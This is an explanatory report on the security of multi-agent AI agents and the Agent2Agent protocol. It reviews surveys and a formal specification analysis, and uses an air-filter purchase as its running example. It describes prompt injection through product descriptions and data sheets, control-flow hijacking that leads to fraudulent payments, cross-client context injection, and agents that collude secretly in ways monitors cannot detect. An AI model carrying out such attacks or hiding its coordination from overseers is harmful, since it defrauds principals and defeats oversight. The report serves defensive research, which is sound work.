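# Security of multi-agent AI systems and agent-to-agent protocols: what research has found and what it lacks

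## How do AI agents exchange messages, and what does securing them mean?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the actions. It can use tools, such as a database or a payment service, and send messages to other agents. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that have separate addresses and can affect one another's outputs. Since 2025 an open standard, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), has given agents from different companies a common way to find one another, log in and hand over work. Security researchers study what an attacker can do through messages between agents, and what would stop it.

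Suppose a company that manages office buildings needs 400 air filters by Friday. Its purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a price and a delivery date, accepts an offer, and has a payment agent send the money. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The building company is the purchasing agent's principal, and the supplier is the principal of its own agent. The payment agent also acts for the building company, although a payment firm wrote it and runs it, so an agent's principal and its operator can be different parties.

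The purchasing agent delegates part of its task when it asks the payment agent to pay. The supplier's agent may in turn delegate the delivery to a haulier's agent. The purchasing agent, supplier's agent and haulier's agent then form a delegation chain, and the building company may never learn that the haulier's agent exists. A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which. In the simplest version of the example, the supplier's agent and the payment agent can each exchange messages with the purchasing agent but not with each other. If the supplier's agent can send its invoice directly to the payment agent, the topology is a triangle, and a false invoice can reach the payment agent without going through the purchasing agent.

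Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that the agent treats as an instruction even though no authorised party gave it. In the example, such text might appear in the supplier's product description and lead the purchasing agent to order too many filters. The attacker does not need to break into the purchasing agent, because the agent has to read product descriptions to do its job.

### One exchange from start to finish

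*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the A2A specification, divides an exchange into six stages. The agent that requests a task is the client, and the agent that performs it is the remote agent.

**Discovery.** The purchasing agent fetches the supplier's Agent Card, a machine-readable document normally kept at a fixed address on the supplier's web domain. The card lists the agent's name and provider, the addresses at which it takes requests, the login methods it accepts, and its skills, each with a description and example requests (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). A client can also get the card from a registry, or its developers can enter the details by hand. According to *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide by Ghumare (2026), the addresses are listed in order of preference, and the client uses the first one whose transport it supports. The supplier writes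 its own card and may leave it unsigned, so the later stages rely on the supplier's own claims about its agent.

**Authentication.** The purchasing agent logs in by one of the methods listed on the card. The method can be an API key (a secret string that identifies the caller), an access token under the OAuth 2.0 standard, or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. The credentials travel with the web connection, outside the A2A message. Each login covers one hop, so if the supplier's agent then contacts the haulier's agent, it logs in there under its own name.

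**Initiation.** The purchasing agent asks the supplier's agent for the price of 400 filters of a given type, delivered by Friday. An A2A message has one or more parts, each holding text, a file or structured data. The supplier's agent can reply at once with a direct message, which may complete the exchange if the question is simple. For longer work, it opens a task with its own identifier and a status that the purchasing agent can follow.

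**Task execution.** The task's status changes from "submitted" to "working". The purchasing agent can check the status at intervals, keep a connection open to receive updates, or provide a web address where the supplier's agent posts them. The supplier's agent should refuse addresses inside private networks, because a purchasing agent could otherwise use it to reach machines behind someone else's firewall. The purchasing agent must check that each posted update concerns a task it created. Ghumare finds these safety rules unusually specific for a protocol.

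The supplier's agent can interrupt the task when it needs something from the purchasing agent. Suppose the supplier has only 250 filters of the right type. Its agent sets the task to "input required" and offers a substitute for the rest. If it needs further credentials, such as those for the company's trade account, it sets the task to "authentication required". The task resumes once the purchasing agent answers. Lotfi and colleagues note that this loop can repeat without limit.

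**Termination.** A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Rejected means that the remote agent has declined the work, which it can do at the start or at any later point, according to Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation. A task that has ended accepts no more messages. The result comes as an artifact, which in the example is a confirmed order with an invoice. The purchasing agent then repeats these stages with the payment agent.

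Several tasks can belong to one conversation, which the remote side labels with a context identifier. Google Cloud defines a context as a collection of interactions, both tasks and messages. The quote for the filters, the order and a later change of delivery address could be three tasks in one context, so the company doesn't have to explain its order again each time. Anyone who can add to a context may therefore influence later work in it.

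Throughout the exchange, the purchasing agent sees the card, the messages, the task's status and the result, but not which model the supplier's agent runs on, what instructions the supplier gave it, which tools it used or whether it passed the work to someone else. This is intentional. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls it "opaque execution", meaning that agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". Companies can therefore connect their agents without revealing how they built them. But as Lotfi and colleagues point out, the client cannot check what the remote agent does with the data and credentials it receives, and people who want to test the whole system have the same problem.

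### Agents and tools

The supplier's agent must check the supplier's stock records before it can promise a delivery date, but A2A has no rules for that step. Agents usually do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to tools and data sources. An MCP server can offer tools (functions that the agent can run), resources (data that it can read) and prompts (reusable templates). Without a shared standard, connecting ten applications to twenty tools would take 200 connectors, one for each pair, whereas MCP requires only 30 implementations, one for each application and each tool.

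*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) uses a restaurant's ordering agent to show where each standard applies, and the filter purchase follows the same pattern. The purchasing agent reads the company's inventory through MCP and finds that the company is 400 filters short. It requests them from the supplier's agent through A2A. The supplier's agent checks its own warehouse system, perhaps also through MCP, which the purchasing agent doesn't see. At checkout, the Universal Commerce Protocol can give the order a fixed structure, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can carry proof that the buyer authorised the purchase, which the recipient can verify.

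For security, MCP and A2A differ mostly in who controls the other end of the connection. An MCP tool has a described input and output, and the host (the application in which the agent runs) controls the connection. With A2A, a remote agent decides how to do the work, can negotiate over the request, and can ask questions. The host's control over MCP also has limits. *MCP, A2A, and Where ACP Went* (martyn, 2026) lists an account with Stripe, an outside payment company, among the things that an agent reaches through MCP. The host then controls whether to connect and what to send, but Stripe determines what comes back. Lotfi and colleagues' description of MCP servers as "under full host control" therefore seems too strong.

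Jones and Blount distinguish MCP from A2A by the type of interaction rather than the type of software. One system may offer both interfaces, and a remote agent's skill that takes a simple request and returns a simple answer could also be an MCP tool. If the supplier's agent only looked up prices by part number, the purchasing agent could treat it as a tool, but there is a reason to use A2A once the supplier's agent offers a substitute.

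### Where the two standards came from

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it in early 2025. Google announced A2A on April 9, 2025, with more than 50 partner companies, and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. IBM Research had released a competing protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), in March 2025, which did much the same job as A2A. In August 2025, martyn reports, the ACP team wound down active development and began to contribute its technology to A2A. Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation that December. On August 17, 2026, by Ghumare's account, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation.

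Version 1.0 of A2A, the first stable specification, dates from March 12, 2026. In November 2026, Rijo gave 1.0.1 as the stable version and reported that 1.1 had reached the release-candidate stage. Products adopt new versions later. MuleSoft, which makes integration software, moved its connector from version 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 in August 2026 and still used 1.0.0 in its November 2 release, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes*. Ghumare, who wrote one of the early A2A guides, says that almost everything in the 2025 guides is now wrong at the level of individual fields. Security findings from 2025 therefore concern an older version of the protocol and need to be checked against 1.0 before they are applied to current systems. MCP has changed too. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the specification of July 28, 2026 as the fifth release, with stricter authorisation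 and a core that no longer depends on the server remembering earlier requests.

How much companies use A2A is hard to tell, because most of the figures come from its backers and count supporters rather than use. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) says the standard runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but not how many tasks pass through it. APIs.io, a catalogue of web services, offers a more direct count. Its page *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers that serve an Agent Card at the standard address, and 258 of these cards (about 61%) conform to version 1.0.0. That count covers only providers in the catalogue, and a published card does not prove that another agent has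 used it. For MCP, Anthropic reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of its software development kits. Downloads include repeat and automated installations, so this figure can't be used to compare MCP's use with A2A's.

### What there is to protect

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the parties entitled to it. The purchasing agent has access to the highest price the company would pay for a filter, and possibly to a rival supplier's quote. Either would be worth money to the supplier. The purchasing agent can leak this information by including it in a message, even if no one steals a password or breaks a cipher.

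Integrity means that data changes only when someone with the right to change it does so. Encryption on the connection protects the invoice on its way from the supplier's agent to the purchasing agent. But the purchasing agent then writes a new message to the payment agent over a second connection. The account number in that message can differ from the one on the invoice even if both connections are secure.

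Getting the filters by Friday also depends on availability, which means the agents must be reachable and answer in time. An attacker could flood the supplier's agent with tasks. A hostile or badly written remote agent could keep asking for clarification. The interruption loop has no built-in end, so the purchasing agent's developers have to set a limit.

Authorisation determines which agent may do what, for whom, and up to what amount. It differs from authentication, which confirms to the payment agent that a request came from the purchasing agent, but not that the company allowed the payment. A2A's own rules cover part of authorisation. For example, a client that asks for a list of tasks should get only those it has permission to see, according to an Agentic AI Foundation guide for developers. But the company must decide whether the purchasing agent may spend €10,000 without a human signature,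 and its software must enforce that decision.

Prompt injection can lead an agent to take an unauthorised action even when authentication works correctly. Suppose a sentence in the product description leads the purchasing agent to order 4,000 filters when the company wanted 400. The purchasing agent logs in with its real credentials, and nobody alters its messages. The payment agent receives a well-formed request from a recognised client and pays, although the company never agreed to the purchase. A spending limit at the payment agent might have caught the order. Comparing the order with the company's original request might also have caught it, provided that request had been sent along with the payment instruction.

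### Why free text is harder to check

Conventional software would guard against the inflated order by checking each field against a rule. For example, the quantity must be a whole number between 1 and 500, and the account number must be on a list of known suppliers. A short program can check both, and the same input always produces the same result. The format also determines what each value is for, so the software treats a number in the quantity field as a quantity, whatever the sender intended.

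Now suppose the supplier's agent writes that it can supply 400 by Friday if the company takes the newer model for part of the order and pays half in advance. This sentence combines an acceptance, a substitution and a new payment condition, and it could be worded in so many ways that no list of permitted values would cover them all. In practice, another language model usually has to interpret it. That model may judge the same text differently on a second reading, and an injected instruction can mislead it. The purchasing agent's own model also receives the company's instructions and the supplier's text as one stretch of language, with no field boundary that reliably separates commands from information.

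A2A is also meant largely for free text. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools, which typically have structured inputs and outputs, and A2A for agents. Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* argues for a separate protocol because "APIs are rigid and deterministic; agents are fluid and autonomous" (an API is the fixed interface through which one program calls another). That rigidity makes a conventional request easy to check.

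Developers can still run ordinary checks on parts of an A2A message, because it may carry structured data beside its text. An agent can also declare on its Agent Card that it uses an extension with stricter rules. The Universal Commerce Protocol is one such extension, and it puts checkout data into fixed fields inside A2A messages. Software can then check the quantity, price and payee while the agents discuss a substitute product in prose. A well-formed field can still hold a wrong value. If 400 becomes 4,000, the field still contains a valid whole number, and the error can be detected only by comparing it with a limit or a record of the original request. Agents also read free text before any order exists. Suppliers write the skill descriptions on their Agent Cards, which Ghumare likens to product copy, and an agent choosing between suppliers reads them before it has logged in anywhere.

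## What do the surveys cover, and where do they disagree?

Researchers have surveyed the security of interacting agents several times since early 2025. The surveys broadly agree that developers can't secure a multi-agent system by securing each agent separately. The filter company could pay for an order it never approved even if its purchasing agent and payment agent each passed their own tests. The surveys disagree about how to classify such a failure, whether to list threats that nobody has observed, and how much testing a threat needs before it counts as established.

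### What each survey takes as its subject

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, catalogues the risks of interacting AI systems. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025; revised April 2026) argues that multi-agent security needs a field of its own, because each existing field covers only a fragment of it. Cryptography has methods for letting parties that distrust one another compute a result together, and distributed-systems research has methods for keeping a network working when some machines fail, but neither field developed them for autonomous agents exchanging free text. Research on AI security has mostly tested one model at a time. The proposed field covers people and institutions as well as software. It would include a phishing email to the purchasing agent's developer, because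 whoever controls the developer's account can reach every agent that the purchasing agent deals with.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has a narrower subject. It divides communication by whether the agent is communicating with a user, another agent, or the environment, which includes tools and data sources. For each type, it describes the protocols, attacks and possible defences.

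Two of the 2026 surveys deal with the gap between threats that people have described and threats that someone has dealt with. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, compare the threats named in 66 studies with the attacks that researchers have actually carried out. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, list 193 threats and score 16 published security frameworks by how well they cover them. (A security framework here is a guide that tells organisations which risks to look for and what to do about them.)

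A third 2026 survey, published in September, sets out how attacks move through multi-agent systems. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cover 197 works. They count two agents that run on the same language model as a multi-agent system, but not a single agent that drafts a plan, criticises it and checks it in separate steps. They accept a result as evidence of a multi-agent security effect only if it depends on the interaction between agents. They treat a result as background if, for example, planted text fools the purchasing agent and the other agents don't affect the outcome.

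The surveys also differ on how useful the multi-agent research from the decades before language models is. Kong and colleagues leave surveys of that work out of their comparison because they think it has little to offer on today's agents, whereas Schroeder de Witt and colleagues draw on it throughout. A classical result suggests that both positions have some merit. It shows that a group can reach correct agreement despite faulty members as long as fewer than a third are faulty. A group of seven can therefore tolerate two, but with three malicious agents among seven, as Yang and colleagues point out, the guarantee no longer applies. This gives a usable limit, but the theory takes the group's size and the number of faulty members as given, and an agent that can start new agents during a run changes both. Agents that share a model or a source of information may also go wrong together, in which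 case a single misleading document could be enough to exceed the limit.

### How Yang and colleagues trace an attack

Yang and colleagues describe an attack by where the attacker starts, which interactions the attack passes through, and what harm results. They distinguish four starting positions. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, such as a web page that an agent reads. A user-level attacker has ordinary user access. A member attacker controls one or more agents. An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as their message router or memory store.

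From there the attack can cross six kinds of interaction, which the authors call interfaces:

- **Admission:** a document, user or new agent enters the system.
- **Message transfer:** one agent sends something to another.
- **State propagation:** an agent writes information into a memory, summary or plan, and it later affects another agent or another run.
- **Authority transfer and action:** a message or decision leads an agent to use a tool, a credential or a delegated power.
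- **Collective commitment:** the outputs of several agents become a vote, a consensus or a final answer.
- **Detection and intervention:** a monitor checks what the agents do and can block or reverse it.

The harm belongs to one or more of seven families. Influence may spread beyond the agent it entered through (containment failure). Agents whose opinions should be independent may secretly coordinate or rely on the same poisoned source (loss of independence). An attacker may corrupt a group decision. An attacker may also push an agent's goal past the limits its principal set. Protected information, which here includes an agent's instructions and the system's topology, may reach an agent with no right to it. Authority granted for one purpose may take effect for another further down the delegation chain (transitive authorisation failure). Finally, an attack may block or use up a resource that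 other agents need.

Their worked example is control-flow hijacking, in which trusted agents pass along outside content until it reaches one with a powerful tool, in this case the ability to run code or send email. The same attack could happen in the filter purchase if someone planted a false bank account in a manufacturer's data sheet on a public website.

1. The supplier's agent reads the data sheet while preparing its offer. The attacker is external, and the false account number has now passed admission.
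2. The supplier's agent includes the account number in its offer to the purchasing agent. This is message transfer.
3. The purchasing agent may save the number in its record of the supplier. That would be state propagation, and next month's order would go wrong too, even if the manufacturer had corrected the data sheet by then.
4. The purchasing agent tells the payment agent to pay, and it does. This is authority transfer and action.

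The result is a transitive authorisation failure. The attacker got paid by using the permission the company gave the payment agent to pay its suppliers. The supplier's agent read a data sheet, the purchasing agent forwarded payment details, and the payment agent paid when the purchasing agent asked, all of which they were allowed to do. To find the fault, someone would have to trace the account number back to the data sheet and see that nobody authorised to set it had done so.

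If the supplier had sent the false number through its own agent, the attacker would be a member, but the later steps would be the same. Defenders could handle both cases with a check at the payment agent, whereas a filter on incoming web pages would miss the supplier's attack.

Besides the path, the paper records eight features of the system that affect how far an attack gets, including the topology, who can join, where memory is kept, which agents hold powerful permissions, and how much a monitor can see.

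### Where the evidence is thick and where it is thin

The survey sorts the attacks in its corpus into eight recurring paths and cites works for each. The table below counts those citations. The survey calls the cited works representative, so the counts show where research has concentrated but are not a full census. A work can appear in several rows, and *FlowSteer*, a 2026 preprint about steering how agents plan their work, appears in four.

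| Path | What the attacker does | Primary works cited | Emerging works cited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admission and composition | Brings in pieces that look harmless until agents combine them | 10 | 5 |
| Propagation and persistence | Spreads influence between agents or leaves it in memory | 11 | 8 |
| Routing and roles | Alters messages on the way, or changes who receives them or which agent does what | 7 | 7 |
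| Coordination and manipulation | Uses member agents to sway a group decision | 13 | 10 |
| Steering through peers or memory | Shifts an agent's goal by way of other agents or stored information | 4, adjacent only | 3 |
| Leakage between agents | Obtains information that another agent holds | 11 | 4 |
| Delegation and authority | Gets an agent to use its permissions for an unapproved purpose | 10 | 9 |
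| Shared resources and control | Blocks or exhausts something that several agents need | 1 | 2 |

Manipulation of group decisions is the most studied topic. Researchers have shown that agents can coordinate secretly, that a single agent can persuade the rest of its group, and that a group can reach a false conclusion from reports that are each true. Attacks that spread between agents are also well studied, with demonstrations that use messages, images, retrieved documents and shared memory.

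The evidence on long-run steering is thin partly because Yang and colleagues set a demanding standard for it. A study has to state which goal the system should protect and what limit applies, then show that interaction pushed the agent past that limit. It isn't enough to show that an agent's answers got worse or that its reasoning changed after talking to others. Steering by peers or stored information is among the most common settings in the 44 evaluations they audit, but few of those evaluations show that an attacker redirected an agent's goal in a way that lasted and broke a stated rule.

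For shared resources, the survey's main set includes only one work with direct evidence. It demonstrated a blocking attack called CORBA, which passes from agent to agent and stops them from responding. The survey also cites work in which uncooperative agents make a shared task run worse. It counts slowness or inaccuracy as an attack on availability only when one party's behaviour takes the service away from others. This leaves largely open whether a flood of requests from one supplier's agent could stop the filter company's purchasing agent from dealing with other suppliers' agents.

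The well-studied paths also have gaps. Researchers have studied how an attack spreads far more than how to clean up afterwards, when several agents may already have stored the false account number in memory. Most studies of routing keep the same agents in the same roles throughout, although a real purchasing agent might deal with a new supplier every week. The survey also found little controlled work on secrets that leak through timing or network traffic.

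Baek and colleagues report a similar pattern. Most attacks in their sample concern planted instructions, poisoned memory and tools, while fewer concern compromises that last from one session to the next or failures of whole systems. Most studies in the sample test single agents, so it overlaps only partly with a corpus restricted to multi-agent systems. The agreement is therefore some evidence that long-run effects have been studied less.

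Many works on an attack path show that researchers can make the attack succeed in a test. Their number is weak evidence of how often the attack happens to companies, and Yang and colleagues warn against reading their corpus as a measure of frequency.

### Components, protocols or paths

Each survey would describe the false bank account differently. Baek and colleagues label every threat as T = ⟨S, B, P, A⟩, where S is the part of the system affected, B is the boundary the attack crosses, P is the security property it violates and A is the kind of system in which someone has tested it. The false bank account would affect the agents' planning and tool use, cross the boundaries between an agent and its environment and between two agents, and violate the integrity of actions and authorisation. The last label would be a sequential pipeline if someone had tested the attack in one.

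These labels help a developer who wants to know which part to repair, and the fourth gives information that a plain list of threats leaves out. They also separate results that are easy to confuse. Baek and colleagues cite two studies of attacks between agents, one on altered messages and one on private data. A chain of agents was especially vulnerable to the altered messages but was among the designs that generally leaked less data, so neither study establishes which topology is safest overall. But the labels don't record the order of events, and an investigator would need to know whether the false number reached the purchasing agent's memory before or after the payment.

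Kong and colleagues' division by communication partner suits someone who is choosing or writing a protocol, because each protocol mostly serves one kind of partner. It works less well where the kinds overlap. For example, a supplier can offer the same price lookup as an MCP tool or as a skill of an A2A agent. A false price would be a risk of communication with the environment if it came through MCP and with another agent if it came through A2A, although the buyer would lose the same amount.

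The path used by Yang and colleagues keeps the order of events and shows every point where a defence could be applied, but it needs much more information about each attack. Someone has to know what each agent received, stored and passed on, and companies that connect through A2A normally hide most of this from one another. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents can hide their coordination so well that even an observer who sees every message cannot tell it from ordinary conversation. If so, no record of messages will reveal the path of some attacks. Yang and colleagues accept part of this, saying that the content of messages cannot prove that agents reached their views independently.

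The path seems the most useful way to describe the false bank account case, because each step is allowed and the fault lies in how the steps connect. If two agents have a hidden agreement, even a complete record of their messages might contain nothing to trace, so a defender would have to look at the outcomes instead.

The surveys' comparison tables don't help much in choosing between them. Kong and colleagues compare their survey with 22 others, and Yang and colleagues compare theirs with 13. In both tables, the team's own survey is the only one with full marks in every column, as expected when the columns are the topics that the team set out to cover. Yang and colleagues say that their table doesn't rank quality.

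### Threats that nobody has observed yet

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues include threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible but that have not yet been widely seen in practice, an approach they call an "anticipatory posture". Developers are still writing the protocols, so they can build defences into the design now rather than add them later to systems that companies already depend on. The researchers compare this with the shift in ordinary computer security from removing malicious software after an infection to refusing access by default. They contrast their approach with MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework that lists known threats to deployed systems.

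The case for planning ahead is strong when a precaution is easy to implement. For example, a protocol field that records where an instruction came from is easy to add before thousands of agents use the protocol, and it would help against several attacks. The case is weaker when a company has to choose between expensive precautions. The company can't use a list of possible threats to decide whether to spend its money on preventing secret collusion between agents or false invoices, because the list doesn't include how often each threat occurs or how much money it could lose.

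Nguyen and colleagues try to separate possible threats from actual ones by sorting them into three levels of maturity: threats that attackers already use, threats supported by a theoretical argument or a working demonstration, and emerging risks. The middle level combines the two kinds of evidence that Baek and colleagues most want to separate. An argument that planted text could pass from a supplier's agent to a payment agent is a reason to run a test, while a demonstration shows that the attack works on at least one system.

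### Whether a list of threats is evidence

Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to produce their list. They first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then prompted the model to look for threats in each part and explain why each differed from those already known for single AI systems. This gave about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an industry certification in agentic AI reviewed them for plausibility, and the team organised the results into 193 main items in nine categories. They planned a separate literature search for every candidate but were still working on this when they published.

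They then scored 16 frameworks against every item on a three-point scale. Non-determinism had the lowest mean score across the frameworks, at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. Non-determinism means that an agent given the same request twice may plan and act differently, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee how it will behave later. The low score is plausible because, as they note, most frameworks assume software that follows a fixed course.

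The Agentic Security Initiative of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, scored best overall, with 65.3% coverage. Yet the authors also report that no framework reached majority coverage in any category. Both can be true if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is a share of the maximum score. The 65.3% would then correspond to an average of 1.96, just below the 2 that the authors set as the minimum they expected. A framework that ignored every threat would still score 33%, so the percentage would overstate coverage.

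Whatever the scale, the scores measure how closely a framework matches this particular list, and some entries on it are weak. According to one, three agents that each review their work three times will multiply costs by 27, and five agents by 243. These figures, 3³ and 3⁵, rest on the assumption that every review by one agent sets off a full round of reviews by the next, and the paper cites no measurement of this in a real system. It also calls the growth factorial, although it is exponential. Another entry concerns dashboards that don't record how blind users navigate with screen readers. That is a real defect, but it involves no attacker, so a security framework that omits it has not obviously failed.

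The list is still useful as a checklist. One entry describes an agent that is allowed to read customer records but not send email, working with an agent that is allowed to send email but not read the records. Each agent's permissions look properly limited, but together they can send the records to an outsider. A company could already test its own system for this. Until someone tests them, the 193 entries are hypotheses, and their number doesn't measure how dangerous multi-agent systems are.

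Baek and colleagues, by contrast, examine only attacks that someone carried out. From their wider literature they selected 22 studies in which researchers attacked a working agent, described how, and released at least some of their code, data or attack material. Sixteen of these tested single agents and six tested multi-agent systems. They also looked at 11 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), ten of which target single agents. So within their sample, researchers have mostly described the threats that depend on several agents and seldom tested them.

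### How far each corpus can be trusted

The six multi-agent studies are only part of the field. Baek and colleagues say that the gaps they report describe their own selection, and their requirement for public material excludes studies with private code. Yang and colleagues list exact web addresses for the materials of 26 multi-agent evaluations. Some of those might fail Baek and colleagues' other conditions, but the difference is large enough to show that the selection missed many studies.

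Yang and colleagues' corpus has a different weakness. Its main set contains 115 works, and a second set, which they use more selectively, contains 82 emerging works. A work enters the main set if it has passed peer review or had at least ten citations by the cutoff date. The main set therefore includes some preprints, which are papers that no journal or conference has reviewed. Two proposed defences in the main set, BlockA2A and SAFEFLOW, appear in the survey's reference list only as preprints. A paper can be cited ten times without anyone having checked its results. The emerging set makes up 42% of the corpus, and without it the survey would have much less evidence on changing membership and inherited permissions.

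The surveys also differ in how easily others could repeat their selection of works. Baek and colleagues name the databases they searched and give the general form of their query. Yang and colleagues describe their search in one sentence and promise to release the list of works with the final version of the paper. Kong and colleagues state the rules they used to choose surveys for their comparison, but they rated each survey's relevance by what they call "subjective feelings". Their survey dates from 2025, before the first stable version of A2A.

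Surveys that report the same gap may be based on the same papers. Baek and colleagues count six multi-agent studies, and five of them also appear in Yang and colleagues' references. Ten of Baek and colleagues' 11 benchmarks come from studies already among the 22 they counted, so the benchmarks add little independent evidence that single-agent tests dominate. Surveys of published work also can't include failed attacks that researchers never wrote up.

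## What weaknesses are in the A2A specification itself?

A specification-level weakness is a gap in a protocol's rules that can make it unsafe even when everyone follows them. Suppose A2A requires the supplier's agent to check who is calling but doesn't specify who may add to an existing conversation. Another customer with a valid login could then join the filter company's conversation and learn the agreed price without breaking a rule. Developers can't find this kind of gap by testing software against the specification, because the software complies with it. If one supplier fixes its own agent, the other suppliers' agents still have the gap.

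The A2A Protocol specification uses capitalised keywords, defined in RFC 2119 (an internet standards document from 1997), to show how binding a rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may set aside if they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences. MAY marks an option that developers can leave out without violating the specification.

Signing an Agent Card is optional. A signature shows who published the card and whether anyone has changed it since, and an Agentic AI Foundation guide calls a card without one "a suggestion". The reference page *A2A agent cards* on specification.website lists signatures and the icon as optional fields and the list of skills as mandatory.

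Many A2A risks come from developers who skip optional safeguards such as card signing. Lotfi and colleagues excluded those risks from A2ABreak by looking only for attacks that still work when every party, including the attacker, is fully compliant. They call a party fully compliant if it follows every MUST and SHOULD in the specification and turns on every optional safeguard.

### How A2ABreak finds a missing rule

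The analysis, published in September 2026, covers version 1.0.0 of the specification and has three stages. In the first, a language model turns the specification's prose into short formal statements. It goes through the text once for definitions, such as the states a task can have, and once for sentences with an RFC 2119 keyword, because a single pass tends to confuse the two. The tool merges the results and checks each statement against the original text, and people review the unclear cases. This stage produced 929 statements.

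The second stage builds a state machine, a map of the states a system can be in and the events that cause transitions between them. For example, a task moves from "working" to "input required" when the remote agent asks a question. Only 283 of the 929 statements describe a state or a transition. Most of the rest concern the contents of messages, such as which fields an object must have. The tool builds one state machine for each of the six phases of an exchange, joins them and removes duplicates. The first version had 245 transitions, and the final one has 37 states and 76 transitions.

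In the third stage, a language model searches the state machine for missing rules. It looks, for instance, for a sensitive transition without a permission check, or a state that an agent can reach without going through the steps that should come first. Lotfi and colleagues define a vulnerability as a triple V = (π, ρ, φ):

- π is a feasible trace, a sequence of transitions that fully compliant parties can carry out.
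- ρ is the violated property, which must be a security goal that the specification states.
- φ is the missing primitive, the mechanism whose absence makes the trace possible.

In the trace for the example of the other customer, that customer logs in, sends a message with the conversation's identifier and receives an answer. This violates confidentiality, and the missing primitive is a record of who owns the conversation. A candidate counts only if no rule in the specification, however weak, blocks the trace.

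A second automated pass then tries to refute each candidate. It rebuilds the trace from the state machine, goes through it step by step, and searches the specification for the supposedly missing rule. Finally, the paper's first three authors review the remaining candidates, spending at most about 15 minutes on each. One run costs $40.97 in model fees, so a team could afford to repeat the analysis for each new version of A2A, although people would still have to review the findings.

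### The eleven findings

Lotfi and colleagues confirmed eleven weaknesses. Their paper explains three in detail. For the other eight, it gives a name, a threat category and the sections concerned, so what each attack would involve is partly open to interpretation.

| Stage | Finding | What can go wrong | What it threatens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | An agent advertises skills that it doesn't have | Confidentiality, integrity |
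| Discovery | Key trust gap in card signatures | A client accepts a signature made with an impostor's key | Confidentiality |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | One client adds to another client's conversation | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Task execution | Leakage after revocation | An open stream of updates continues after the client has lost its access rights | Confidentiality |
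| Task execution | Artifact chunk integrity gap | A result sent in pieces arrives altered or incomplete | Integrity |
| Task execution | Concurrent access | Something changes between a permission check and the action it allowed | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Task execution | Unverified webhook address | Updates go to an address that the client doesn't control | Availability, confidentiality |
| Interruption | Authorisation scope amplification | An agent obtains wider permissions partway through a task | Confidentiality, integrity |
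| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | Nobody can tell which agent in a chain wants a credential, or for whom | Confidentiality |
| Interruption | Circular delegation deadlock | Agents wait for one another in a circle | Availability |
| Interruption | No timeout from interrupted states | A paused task waits forever | Availability |

Eight of the eleven weaknesses threaten confidentiality. None belongs to the authentication stage, but the study assumes secure connections and excludes transport-layer problems, so this is only weak evidence that A2A logins are safe.

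The webhook weakness can remain even when a remote agent correctly refuses addresses inside private networks. An attacker could instead give the public address of an uninvolved company, which would then receive the updates.

### Contexts without an owner

The supplier's agent answers using the history of the whole context, which can cover several tasks. A2A ties each task to the client that created it but doesn't do the same for contexts, which have no field for their creator and no access token. Under section 3.4.3, a client may start a new task in an existing context by supplying only the context's identifier.

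Suppose a rival property manager also buys from the supplier. Its agent logs in with its own credentials and starts a task under the filter company's context identifier. The supplier's agent checks only that the context and task identifiers are consistent, and the request passes because it has no task identifier yet. The supplier's agent answers with access to the filter company's history and may reveal prices or earlier approvals. The rival's messages also become part of that history and can distort the filter company's next order.

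Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record the authenticated creator of each context as its owner, and accept messages only from the owner and those the owner has authorised. The owner could still share a conversation by inviting others.

The attacker needs a valid context identifier, and the paper assumes they know one. A long random identifier is almost impossible to guess, although it could leak through a log file. Other identifiers are more predictable. In an account published by the Agentic AI Foundation, one development team describes building each context identifier from the application, user and session names. The receiving agent reads the user's name from the identifier and looks up data with that user's permissions. The team does this because the specification has "no first class place to say who is asking", and warns that the method works because the team controls both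 agents. If another company copied the method for an agent open to outsiders, an attacker who guessed an identifier could gain someone else's permissions as well as their history.

It is debatable whether the specification permits the attack. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from a project that builds identity tools for agents, interprets section 13.1 as requiring an authorisation check on every A2A operation, limited to what the caller may access. That would include starting a task in someone else's context. Lotfi and colleagues read the same section as covering only tasks. On AGNTCY's reading, the supplier's agent would have to make some check before letting the rival in. But a policy that lets any customer join any context would still comply, because no rule makes a context belong to whoever started it. Lotfi and colleagues settled such cases in advance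 by instructing their tool to count a required outcome with no mechanism for reaching it as a missing primitive.

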